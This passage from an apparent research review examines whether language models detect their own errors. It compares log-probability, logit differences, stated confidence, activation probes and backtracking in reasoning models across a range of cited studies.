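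Work on larger models supports only part of the account. Moreno Cencerrado et al. and Ying et al. could read information about correctness or truth from models with 70 billion parameters. Neither group tested whether a model's own verdict depends on that information, or whether activations after the answer predict successful corrections. Larger models may also rely less on the question alone than Qwen does, but a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways can't establish a trend.

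The results are also harder to extend to models that reason before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before generation to predict whether OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS would succeed, and found that the predictions got worse as the model reasoned more. The newline tests of error detection used short answers without reasoning. The newline results are a reason to run the same interventions on larger open models, but they aren't evidence that current systems detect their errors in the same way.

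## Could a simpler account explain these results?

Most of the evidence for a second signal comes from comparisons in which stated confidence, or activations at the newline, predict something that log-probability does not. Simpler accounts could also explain these results. Log-probability might miss part of the decision signal, or stated confidence might reflect a willingness to stick with an answer regardless of its merits. The language model might only be recognising hard questions, or it might just continue processing the same evidence after it answers, as in the post-decisional model.

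### Is log-probability a fair measure of the decision signal?

Log-probability did no better than chance at predicting which of its wrong trivia answers Gemma would reject. This counts against a first-order model only if log-probability captures what the decision signal contains, and it may not. A model might give its chosen answer a probability of 0.40 on two questions, with the runner-up at 0.38 on the first and no alternative above 0.02 on the second. The log-probabilities are the same, but the logit gap between the answer and the runner-up is ln(0.40/0.38) = 0.05 on the first question and at least ln(0.40/0.02) = 3.0 on the second. A first-order system that judged answers by this gap could reject the first answer and endorse the second.

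In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether logits reflect the evidence behind a choice or only a rough preference. Their benchmark is statistical decision confidence, the probability that a choice is right given a single noisy signal, d. This is the confidence of an ideal first-order observer. Nobody can observe d directly in a language model, so they used the answer-logit difference in its place:

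LD = ℓ_A − ℓ_B

where ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the logits of the two possible answers. The sign of LD determines the choice, and its size gives the strength of the preference.

If LD behaves like d, the model's choices should follow the evidence in the image, and LD should rise and fall with that evidence. A rough preference could also meet both conditions. A stricter condition is that, among equally hard images, the model should be right more often when LD is larger. The size of LD should also follow the X-pattern described earlier.

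Qwen2.5-VL 7B met all four conditions when it judged contrast, size and shape. In the contrast task, the size of LD separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the actual difference in contrast and 0.926 for both together. LD still predicted correctness among images with similar contrast differences. But when Gemma 4 12B judged shapes, the strength of the stimulus was a better predictor than LD, scoring 0.908 compared with 0.815.

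LD also met the stricter conditions when Qwen compared the populations of two cities, the task most like trivia. But Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, and the size of LD separated its right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59. So a logit difference can behave like an ideal observer's signal and still predict correctness poorly, because the evidence behind it is weak.

These results make logits a reasonable measure of the decision signal in two-choice tasks, but they give less support for using logits this way in trivia. If a model puts all its probability on two answers, the chosen one has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−|LD|)), so LD and log-probability contain the same information. An open question has thousands of possible answers, so the same log-probability can occur with different values of LD.

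The tests also can't show whether LD already represents a probability of being right or only raw evidence. If it is raw evidence, the same LD might mean a 90% chance of being right for a clear image and 70% for a noisy one. Kumaran and colleagues point out that telling these possibilities apart would require varying the reliability of the evidence independently of its strength. Similarly, on trivia questions, a model that had learned that its preferences are unreliable on some topics could lower its confidence there. Its confidence would then differ from log-probability, even though the decision signal would still be its only evidence about which answer was right.

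The decision signal may also contain irrelevant information. Kumaran and colleagues imagine a model that has to say which of two items appeared more often in an experiment, but can't separate this from how familiar the items are in general. Similarly, "burrow" might have a high probability partly because it is a common word. A confidence calculation that discounted familiarity could catch the error without any new evidence about hares. Likewise, one that corrected for Qwen's bias against "below" could catch errors in the size task.

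In one of these tasks, a later judgement did follow the decision signal closely. When Qwen could withhold its contrast answers, LD predicted which ones it withheld with an AUROC of 0.840. The difference in contrast alone had an AUROC of 0.796, and adding it to LD raised the AUROC only to 0.843. A first-order account predicts this pattern, which is quite unlike Gemma's behaviour on trivia. However, the experiment did not record stated confidence, so it could not show whether a second signal also contributed.

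Kumaran's study of commitment offers a better comparison, because its multiple-choice questions list every possible answer. He calculated the probability of the chosen option from the logits of all the options and calibrated it on separate questions. He then tested how well this option probability and two forms of stated confidence predicted whether a model would later withhold its answer. Across eight combinations of model and question set, a median of 45% of what the measures jointly explained was common to them. A median of 34% came only from the stronger form of stated confidence, and 11% only from option probability.

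Stated confidence therefore contains information about the later decision that the probability of the chosen option does not. Some of that information could still come from the runner-up's probability, which the analysis did not include. With four options and a top probability of 0.40, the runner-up's probability can be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40.

The same study also suggests that the two kinds of confidence overlap more in some models than in others. Kumaran compared the direction in the activations that separated high from low stated confidence with the direction that separated high from low option probability. In Gemma 4 31B, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers where the coming decision was easiest to read. In Gemma 3 27B, which provided most of the evidence on error detection, the similarity was about 0.80, and he considered the directions too alike to test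 their effects separately. This makes it harder to claim that Gemma 3 has two cleanly separate signals, but it doesn't show that the model has only one, since two signals that usually agree can point in similar directions.

### Does stated confidence express commitment instead of correctness?

If stated confidence is not mainly about correctness, its advantage over log-probability is also weaker evidence that the model evaluates its answers. Kumaran's study tests whether it is. Models rated each answer in a separate prompt, using either one of ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. The prompt for that decision showed the question and answer but not the rating. It also included a warning that some questions had no correct option and advice to be cautious.

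The four models that answered without reasoning were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They correctly answered 54% to 65% of questions on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and 29% to 49% on MMLU-Pro, an academic test with ten options per question. The next table shows how well each measure predicted correctness and how much better it predicted the decision to withhold the answer.

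| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Median advantage in predicting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Option probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |
| Stated confidence (phrases) | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence (0–100) | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |

Removing the warning from the prompt made the models less cautious. For example, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%. Stated confidence still predicted the decision to withhold an answer better than it predicted correctness in nearly every combination.

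The advantage alone doesn't show that stated confidence is about commitment. Suppose the person watching the dots withholds her answer whenever her confidence is below 0.7. Her confidence then predicts her decision perfectly, but it predicts whether she is right only as well as her evidence allows. Kumaran recognises this and compares two accounts. In one, stated confidence is a noisy measure of the evidence for the answer, and the model withholds the answer when that measure is too low. In the other, stated confidence also contains a separate tendency to commit that is unrelated to correctness.

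To tell the accounts apart, he relies on the finding described earlier. The part of stated confidence that option probability could not predict still predicted the decision, but not correctness. He argues that if there were no separate tendency, this part would be pure noise and would predict neither.

That prediction does not follow if the decision depends on the same noisy measure as the rating. Suppose that stated confidence is the sum of a signal about correctness and random noise of equal variance, and that the model withholds its answer whenever the sum is below its median. The noise alone then predicts the decision with an AUROC of 0.83, because negative noise can push the sum below the median, but it predicts correctness only at chance (0.50). Kumaran found this pattern, yet the system in the example has no separate tendency to commit. A mistaken estimate of correctness would produce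 the same pattern if both the rating and the decision relied on it.

His subtraction also assumes a straight-line relation between stated confidence and option probability. If the relation is curved, the remainder will still contain some information about option probability. In several combinations, the remainder predicted correctness slightly worse than chance, with AUROCs as low as 0.40. He interprets this as evidence that the remainder isn't extra information about correctness, but a poor straight-line fit could also contribute to the below-chance scores.

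These objections do not undermine the finding that stated confidence added little information about correctness beyond what option probability provided. In the joint analysis, a median of only 2% of what all the measures explained about correctness came from the stated measures alone. Kumaran likens option probability to a first-order signal and stated confidence to a second-order one, because the model states its confidence after choosing and that confidence only partly overlaps with option probability. But a second signal is useful for detecting errors because it contains evidence that the decision signal does not. Stated confidence lacks such evidence, so it is more like the noisy copy described earlier.

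Gemma 4's activations just after the answer are stronger evidence for commitment. Kumaran scored each of 2,000 trials with the probe that predicted the later decision, and the scores formed two clusters. The smaller cluster contained about 15.7% of the trials, close to the 15.3% of answers the model later withheld. This looks more like a choice already made than a graded estimate of correctness. The clusters would be weaker evidence if they appeared only in trials used to train the probe, because a probe with thousands of weights can separate its own training examples almost perfectly.

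In the error-detection study, Gemma's stated confidence predicted which of its wrong answers it would reject. This shows that its confidence ratings and its verdicts on those answers have something in common, which could be a willingness to stand by certain answers. It can't show that confidence tracks correctness, because every answer in that comparison was wrong.

The verdicts themselves are harder to explain this way. Gemma rejected 31% of its wrong trivia answers and only about 1.5% of its right ones, so a rejection raises the odds that an answer is wrong about 20-fold. Log-probability barely distinguished the wrong answers that Gemma rejected from those it endorsed, so the verdict probably adds information that log-probability lacks. Even if all of the roughly 80 right answers that Gemma rejected were in the fifth of right answers with the lowest log-probabilities, it would have rejected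 only about 7% of that fifth. A rejection there would still raise the odds of an error about fourfold, assuming that Gemma rejected wrong answers at the same 31% rate.

The commitment account could explain this if Gemma commits more readily to right answers. In Kumaran's experiment, the models did withhold wrong answers more often than right ones in all eight combinations, by 3 to 22 percentage points. But readiness to commit would then have to contain evidence about correctness, so it would not replace an evaluation of the answer. The results for trivia and multiple-choice questions may differ because of the format. When the model sees every option before it chooses, option probability may already include most of the evaluation that, for an open question, has to wait until the answer is complete.

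### Is the model only recognising hard questions?

A model could also reject "burrow" without considering the answer, because it tends to get questions about obscure animal terms wrong. It would then reject more wrong answers than right ones, since it makes more errors on hard questions.

The most direct test is to change the answer and keep the question the same. In the error-detection study, Gemma endorsed far fewer of the wrong answers supplied by GPT-4o than of its own right answers to the same set of questions. Orgad and colleagues' probe also improved accuracy by choosing among several answers to each question. Question difficulty can't explain either result, because it doesn't change with the answer.

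Question difficulty could still contribute when a model judges its own greedy answers. Greedy decoding gives only one answer per question, so researchers can't vary the answer without supplying one the model would not have given. Difficulty seems to matter more in Qwen 2.5 7B than in Gemma, which lost almost all of its sensitivity to errors when Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the answer.

Another way to measure how much the answer contributes is to ask the model for its confidence both before and after it answers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models. Each model estimated its chance of success, answered the question and then estimated the chance that its answer was right. There were 1,800 questions each on factual recall, logic and mathematics.

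Confidence estimates made after answering generally predicted correctness better than those made before, but most of the improvements were modest. They were largest in mathematics, where a written solution gives the model new text to check, and smaller for factual recall, the area closest to the trivia experiments. For the two proprietary models on logic questions, estimates made before answering (AUROC 0.73) separated right from wrong answers better than estimates made afterwards. This is an exception to the abstract's claim that estimates made afterwards are consistently more discriminative.

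Kale also trained probes to predict correctness from the open models' activations, both before and after the models answered. The next table shows how much the best probe improved on the AUROC of the model's own stated confidence at the same stage.

| Type of question | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Logic | +0.09 | +0.15 |

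For factual recall, the probe's advantage over stated confidence was about the same before and after answering, so answering seems to have added little information that the probe could detect but that wasn't reflected in the model's stated confidence. For logic, the advantage was larger after answering, which suggests that the finished answer added more of this information.

Kale then trained a predictor to estimate, from activations before the answer, the confidence that a probe would assign after it. The predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration, so part of what appears to be an evaluation of the answer can be predicted from the question. But better calibration need not mean better discrimination, since lowering every estimate of an overconfident model can also reduce calibration error. The predictor might also use information about the answer itself, because under greedy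 decoding the question determines the answer, and the activations before the first token already make some answers more likely than others. Its success therefore does not show that the model's confidence depends only on the question's difficulty.

Kumaran's probes in Gemma 4 predicted the decision to withhold much better just after the answer than at the end of the question. This appears to be stronger evidence for the role of the answer, but the earlier position also came before the list of options, so the improvement could come from the options, the chosen answer, or both. A probe placed after the options but before the chosen answer would separate the two effects.

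He also controlled for difficulty directly, by measuring how often GPT-4o answered each SimpleQA question correctly in 20 attempts. After he had controlled for correctness and option probability, adding this measure changed the remaining predictive power of stated confidence by less than two percentage points. Difficulty for GPT-4o is an imperfect substitute for difficulty for another model, but it should capture much of what makes a question obscure or confusing.

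*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models, like people, are underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, so their confidence varies too little with difficulty. If confidence were simply a well-calibrated estimate of difficulty, it would not show this pattern, but a poor estimate could produce it.

The near-zero cosine similarity between Gemma's verdict and P(IK) probes doesn't rule out the difficulty account, because probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated scores. In Kumaran's work on Gemma 4, the probes for correctness and for withholding also had a cosine similarity near zero (−0.01), even though the two outcomes were related, as the model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. Gemma's loss of sensitivity when the answer was corrupted is much better evidence that its verdicts depend on the answer.

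A question's difficulty also doesn't indicate which other answer to choose, so it can't explain why Gemma usually picked the right label when it rejected and replaced a wrong one on MNLI. The second choice in the decision signal might have helped, and so might a separate evaluation.

### Is the evaluation just a later look at the same evidence?

The newline comes after the answer, so a post-decisional model could explain why the newline contains information that was missing when the language model chose. The second-order model also allows the evaluative signal to develop after the choice, so timing can't distinguish the two accounts. They differ in whether the evaluation still contains the decision signal and whether the choice itself affects confidence.

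If the evaluation contains the decision signal, errors made with a strong preference should be harder to detect. In the example with two equally noisy impressions of the dots, the strength of the first impression predicts which errors the person detects, with an AUROC of about 0.68 for that prediction. The AUROC is still about 0.64 if the second impression has half as much noise and she weights the two correctly. In a second-order model where the two signals have independent noise, it is 0.50, because the strength of her original preference does not affect whether she detects the error.

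Gemma's log-probability scored 0.481 among its wrong answers in the main text and 0.530 in the appendix. Both figures are closer to the second-order prediction with independent noise than to the post-decisional one. A post-decisional rating should also depend partly on the signal that chose the answer. In the interventions on stated confidence, however, changing the activations at the token before the answer did not affect Gemma's rating, which is consistent with the log-probability results.

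This argument depends on how well log-probability measures the decision signal. If the lead over the runner-up is a better measure, and it predicts which errors Gemma detects, the post-decisional model becomes plausible again. The interventions are also limited because they changed only one position at a time, so the model could still use the same evidence from the question at later tokens.

### Does seeing its own choice change a model's confidence?

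Another test is whether the choice itself has an effect. In the post-decisional model, it adds nothing to evidence that the decision-maker still has. This is hard to test in people because they usually remember what they chose. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made use of the fact that a language model has access to its earlier answer only if the prompt includes it, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*.

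Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was a city's latitude. A second prompt repeated the exchange, with the model's first answer either shown or replaced with "xx", and asked for a final answer. It also included advice from a fictional second model. This advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was replaced with "xx". The researchers tested 2,000 questions in every condition and measured confidence from the logits of the two options.

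| Advice | First answer hidden: changed | First answer shown: changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Opposed the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Agreed with the first answer | near 0% | 0% |

The figure of about 12% follows from the averages the paper reports. Showing the answer also raised confidence in it. Without advice, confidence in the first answer stayed almost exactly where it should have been when the answer was hidden, but averaged 0.21 too high when the answer was shown. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, also changed their answers less often when those answers were shown.

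One of the two simpler explanations the researchers tested was that the model copied its earlier answer without reading the question again. They gave it an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and sometimes showed it the wrong answer as its own. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer, so it was not copying blindly. Copying could still have more influence on hard questions, where the model has less reason to override the answer it is shown.

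The model might also give more weight to anything in the prompt than to facts stored in its parameters. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained both the evidence and the earlier answer. The effect persisted. The model changed its answer on 17.2% of trials when it could see that answer and on 33.2% when it could not.

But the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The model switched away from that answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with its own choices. They also connect the effect to second-order accounts, in which people use their choices as evidence about what led to them.

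The results clearly contradict the simplest post-decisional model, in which the choice has no effect. They don't fit rational second-order inference well either. The language models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, so each answer is partly random. This randomness adds no information about the city's latitude, and a model can recompute its original preference from the question. Seeing the answer should therefore not raise the model's confidence, but confidence rose by 0.21.

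The test with another model's answer is even harder to reconcile with rational inference. A second-order observer can judge someone else's choice in the same way as her own. In the earlier example, when X_conf is 0 and the two signals have a noise correlation of 0.6, her confidence in her own choice is 0.69. If an equally reliable person with independent noise made the same choice, the observer's confidence in it would be 0.84, because that choice provides more new evidence. By contrast, the language model favoured an answer only when the prompt presented it as the model's own. It may have had little reason to trust the other model, since this prompt described that model's size, whereas the prompts with advice stated the adviser's accuracy.

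A second-order model with mistaken beliefs could explain part of this, because a system that overestimates the reliability of its own choices will be overconfident once it sees them. But it would also need different beliefs about another model's choices. A preference for consistency, perhaps learned in training, explains both results more simply. The model's response to advice shows that it does not update rationally in general. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it would change an ideal observer's, while supporting advice changed it only 1.1 times as much.

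The experiment comes close to the test that Fleming and Daw's theory requires, but it measured confidence from the logits for a new answer. This confidence was therefore the decision signal for the second choice, not an evaluation of the first. The main results also compare average confidence with the ideal, so they don't show whether seeing the choice helps a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which is the second-order model's more useful prediction. The finding that a visible choice raises confidence therefore can't show which account explains Gemma's verdicts on trivia, where the answer was always visible.

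### How the accounts compare

The next table compares the rival accounts and the second-order model with the main findings. "Fuller first-order signal" means a decision signal that includes information about competing answers.

| Finding | Fuller first-order signal | Commitment | Difficulty | Post-decisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability doesn't predict which wrong answers Gemma rejects | If the runner-up matters | Yes | If log-probability misses difficulty | Not expected | If the signals share little noise |
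| 87% of the trivia answers that Gemma rejects are wrong | If those answers had low chances of being right | If commitment tracks correctness | If those questions are very hard | Yes | Yes |
| Verdicts differ between answers to the same question | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seeing its own choice raises a model's confidence | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, but not by this much |

The second-order model fits every row at least partly, but it is the most flexible account because the noise in each signal and the correlation between the signals can take many values. No experiment has estimated these values for a language model's trivia answers, so some of the second-order model's success comes from choosing values that match the results.

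The simpler accounts can also be true together. A model might take the runner-up answer into account, be less confident on hard questions and favour any answer it treats as its own. That combination could produce all four findings without a separate source of evidence about the answer. It would also have to explain why Gemma became more accurate on neutral MNLI items by changing its answers, although a bias in the first prompt could account for that gain.

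## What changes when a model reasons before it answers?

The experiments on Gemma's verdicts required the model to give its first answer without reasoning. A reasoning model first writes a trace, which is text that works towards an answer. The trace might start with "burrow", continue with "Wait, hares don't dig", and end with "form". Researchers call this change backtracking. It can correct an error before the final answer appears, and the argument about greedy decoding doesn't rule out such corrections.

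### Which parts of the first-order argument survive?

Writing a trace changes the decision signal because it changes the model's input. At the start, the model computes p(answer | question). Partway through, it computes p(answer | question, trace so far), which can rank the answers differently. Suppose "burrow" starts with a probability of 0.45 and "form" with 0.35. After the model has written that hares rest in a shallow hollow in the grass, the probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.65. The same signal now ranks "form" first, so the model can reject its earlier answer without a separate evaluative signal. This resembles the post-decisional model, with the later evidence coming from further computation.

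The argument still applies to a short final answer. Once the trace is complete, greedy decoding returns the answer that ranks highest given that trace, so the logits at that point can't favour another one. But they may be a poor guide to how strongly the model favours the answer overall, which depends on every trace it could have written:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(trace | question) × p(answer | question, trace)

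Suppose a model's most likely line of reasoning has a probability of 0.4 and leads to "burrow" 90% of the time and "form" 10% of the time. Its other lines of reasoning lead to "form" 80% of the time and "burrow" 20%. Overall, "form" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, but a model that follows the most likely line answers "burrow" with a token probability of 0.9. Sampling several lines of reasoning could expose this error without giving the model any new knowledge.

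Kumaran found signs of this problem in four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and GPT-OSS-120B. The probability of the chosen option no longer consistently predicted correctness better than stated confidence, which did better in four of the seven combinations of model and benchmark where he could measure both. He attributes this to uncertainty being spread along the trace, and notes that researchers haven't agreed on a better log-probability measure. Comparing stated confidence with the log-probability of the final answer is therefore an even weaker test of first-order accounts for reasoning models than it was for Gemma's trivia answers.

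### Confidence with and without reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested how reasoning affects stated confidence in DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model further trained on traces from the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They asked it 270 open-ended questions, nearly all on facts or mathematics, and requested an answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting the trace off at a set number of tokens, and by adding "Wait" to make the model continue if it stopped too early.

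They also calculated semantic entropy from ten short answers to each question, which together took about as many tokens as 200 tokens of reasoning.

| Measure of confidence | Facts: accuracy | Facts: AUROC | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, without reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated, after 200 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy of ten short answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

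Across all the questions, stated confidence without reasoning had an AUROC of only 0.56, and the model was overconfident. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, so the model still rated its typical error as much more likely right than wrong.

The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning improved the confidence ratings on them while barely changing accuracy. In mathematics, reasoning also changed which problems the model solved, so its effect on confidence is harder to isolate. The comparison with semantic entropy has a similar problem, because that measure evaluates the most common short answer rather than the answer the model gives after reasoning.

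Podolak and Verma overstate their results when they conclude that the model has no hidden confidence it can report directly and must first explore alternative answers in writing. An AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions is better than guessing, and Gemma's ratings reached 0.74 on trivia without reasoning. They also measured only what the model stated, so its activations could have contained information about its errors that was missing from the ratings.

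### How much can another reader recover?

If the useful information is in the trace, another model should be able to recover it by reading the trace. Podolak and Verma had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, list the answers that each trace considered and then predict which one DeepSeek would give. They measured GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty by the entropy of its prediction. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this uncertainty separated DeepSeek's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence.

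A private evaluative signal is therefore not needed to explain how well DeepSeek's confidence separates right from wrong answers after long reasoning. The finding also fits the earlier result that Magistral could rate its answers without the newline.

But the result doesn't show that DeepSeek lacks a private signal. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so each accounts for about a third of the variation in the other's ranking. Similar AUROCs can't establish whether DeepSeek's confidence still predicts correctness once the reader's score is known, which is the decisive test.

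The system prompt may also have put statements of confidence into the text, since DeepSeek was instructed to keep re-evaluating its confidence and to reason about it explicitly. In a sample trace about the location of the Fitzwilliam Museum, the model wrote that its confidence was high and gave reasons. A reader could pick up such remarks even if they originated in a private evaluation. When the model raises an alternative in a trace and dismisses it, a hidden signal could likewise have prompted the alternative. The experiment therefore shows that the text contains information about confidence, but doesn't establish where that information originated.

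### Can a probe tell when an intermediate answer is right?

Researchers can use probes to check whether a model evaluates its answers before the reasoning trace ends. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each trace at expressions such as "wait" and "double-check", and used another model to extract and grade the answer in each passage. They then trained a small network on the final-layer activations at the end of each passage to predict whether its answer was right. In many cases, a linear probe was enough to make this prediction.

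For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The paper's general statement that all scores exceeded 0.7 does not hold for the logic puzzles. Probes trained on the two easier mathematics sets did worse on logic, at 0.56 and 0.63. On one mathematics set, the probe also predicted whether an answer was correct before the model had finished writing it, though less accurately.

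Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end the reasoning as soon as an answer scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the Llama model used about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same token count.

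They conclude that reasoning models contain information about correctness but don't use it efficiently. The savings support this but don't show that the probe evaluates each answer separately. A probe that detected only how easy the problem was would also beat a fixed cut-off, because it would stop early on easy problems and let the model continue on hard ones. A stricter test would compare the probe's scores for right and wrong intermediate answers within the same trace.

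The probe's location also limits what it can show about causes. Final-layer activations at the end of a passage determine the next token, so they may reflect whether the model is about to write "Wait". *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) notes that the final layer is also a poor place to intervene, because the computations that produced the signal have already taken place.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced more closely how a model checks its answers, using a task whose prompt contains the right result. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model wrote out attempts and labelled each one as working or not. A linear probe on the activations just before the label could usually predict the label with over 90% accuracy,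 and adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model declare success when it had failed.

Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads attended strongly to the target number when an attempt succeeded. Disabling as few as three of them stopped the model from recognising correct solutions. In this task, the model has a useful way to evaluate an attempt that is separate from the process that proposed it, because it can compare the result with the target. A trivia question has no such target, so this mechanism can't explain how a model would reject "burrow".

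### Where does backtracking come from?

Reasoning models learn to backtrack during training, but Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that part of the mechanism is already present in the base model. They compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They used GPT-4o to mark the backtracking in 300 reasoning traces, ran both models on the traces, and averaged each model's activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They then subtracted the overall average to get a steering direction for each model.

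At layer 10, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. The direction from the base model did not directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract. Training seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

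The meaning of that representation is unclear. An error signal should be strong when the reasoning has gone wrong and weak otherwise, but this representation was active through much of the text and predicted natural backtracking poorly. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several influences on backtracking. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though less than the steering direction did. The study covered only one reasoning model.

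### Does backtracking use the same evaluative signal?

In their error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on the signal found at the newline. The model would evaluate each intermediate answer after writing it, and backtrack if it rated the answer poorly. They cite Ward and colleagues, but offer this only as a hypothesis, and their own experiments used models that answered without reasoning.

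*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes asking models to rate their confidence after each answer they proposed in a reasoning trace, then finding the direction in the activations that separated high from low ratings. Steering along this direction changed both the stated confidence and the probability that the model would backtrack next. The effect on backtracking was about as large as that of steering along a direction taken from examples of backtracking. Steering along the confidence direction from the start of generation shortened the traces at similar accuracy.

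The steering result is good evidence that stated confidence and backtracking share some internal basis, but weaker evidence that backtracking depends on detecting errors. Kumaran's work suggests that stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, and a model that is ready to commit would be unlikely to backtrack. Steering would therefore have the same effect if the direction controlled commitment and contained little information about correctness.

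The pattern of backtracking also raises doubts about whether a precise error signal triggers it. Across three 32-billion-parameter models, about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, although the models proposed an answer about eight times on average. Most of this rechecking therefore left the answer unchanged. Some of it may have been useful confirmation, but a precise signal should seldom make a model recheck an answer that is already right.

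A model can also change its answer without any visible doubt. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason through repeated internal steps without writing text. It counts a backtrack when one answer leads for at least three steps, then another leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. Models backtracked in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance.

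These reversals fit the post-decisional model, in which further processing changes the ranking of answers. That model can explain the counts without a separate signal that judges the first answer, even though the reversals look like error correction. To test Kumaran and colleagues' hypothesis, researchers would need to find the direction that affects verdicts on completed answers and show that removing it reduces backtracking more after wrong intermediate answers than after right ones.

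### Do models act on their confidence?

Besides backtracking, a model can act on an evaluation by withholding its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* studied this in a four-phase experiment. In the first phase, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the second, they got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of the full set in the first phase. It had therefore probably answered about 60% of the withheld questions correctly in the first phase.

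GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase, calculated from its logits, predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. Stated confidence further improved the prediction of abstention in all four models tested, although it was worse at predicting correctness.

The third phase steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction derived from 25 correct answers with a large lead over the option to abstain and 25 with a small lead. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme, 28.2% without steering, and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

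Steering controls whether Gemma abstains, but it may not do so by changing an estimate of correctness. The researchers built the steering direction from the contrast between answering and abstaining, so the direction already contains that contrast. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving from the fifth option, abstaining, to the other four. But under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when the fifth option is the most probable, so this explanation is close to a restatement of the result.

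In the final phase, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction exactly. When its calculated confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time even when the threshold was only 46%. Gemma rarely abstained with the original wording, so the researchers chose a more effective prompt from 20 paraphrases.

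Gemma and GPT-4o gave these answers without written reasoning. In Kumaran's later study of commitment, the link between stated confidence and withholding an answer also appeared in the four reasoning models. Stated confidence predicted the models' decisions better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The prompts for the rating and the decision both contained the reasoning trace, so the same written doubts could explain why the two agreed.

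### Can an internal signal decide when to revise?

Stopping early saves tokens, but using a signal to decide when to revise could also raise accuracy. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested this and found little benefit. Activations distinguished right from wrong reasoning even when the stated confidence was nearly the same. Yet choosing the sampled trace with the lowest error score did no better than choosing at random, and much worse than a majority vote. Asking the model to try again lowered its accuracy. Even when the researchers used the answer key to request corrections only where needed, accuracy rose by 1%.

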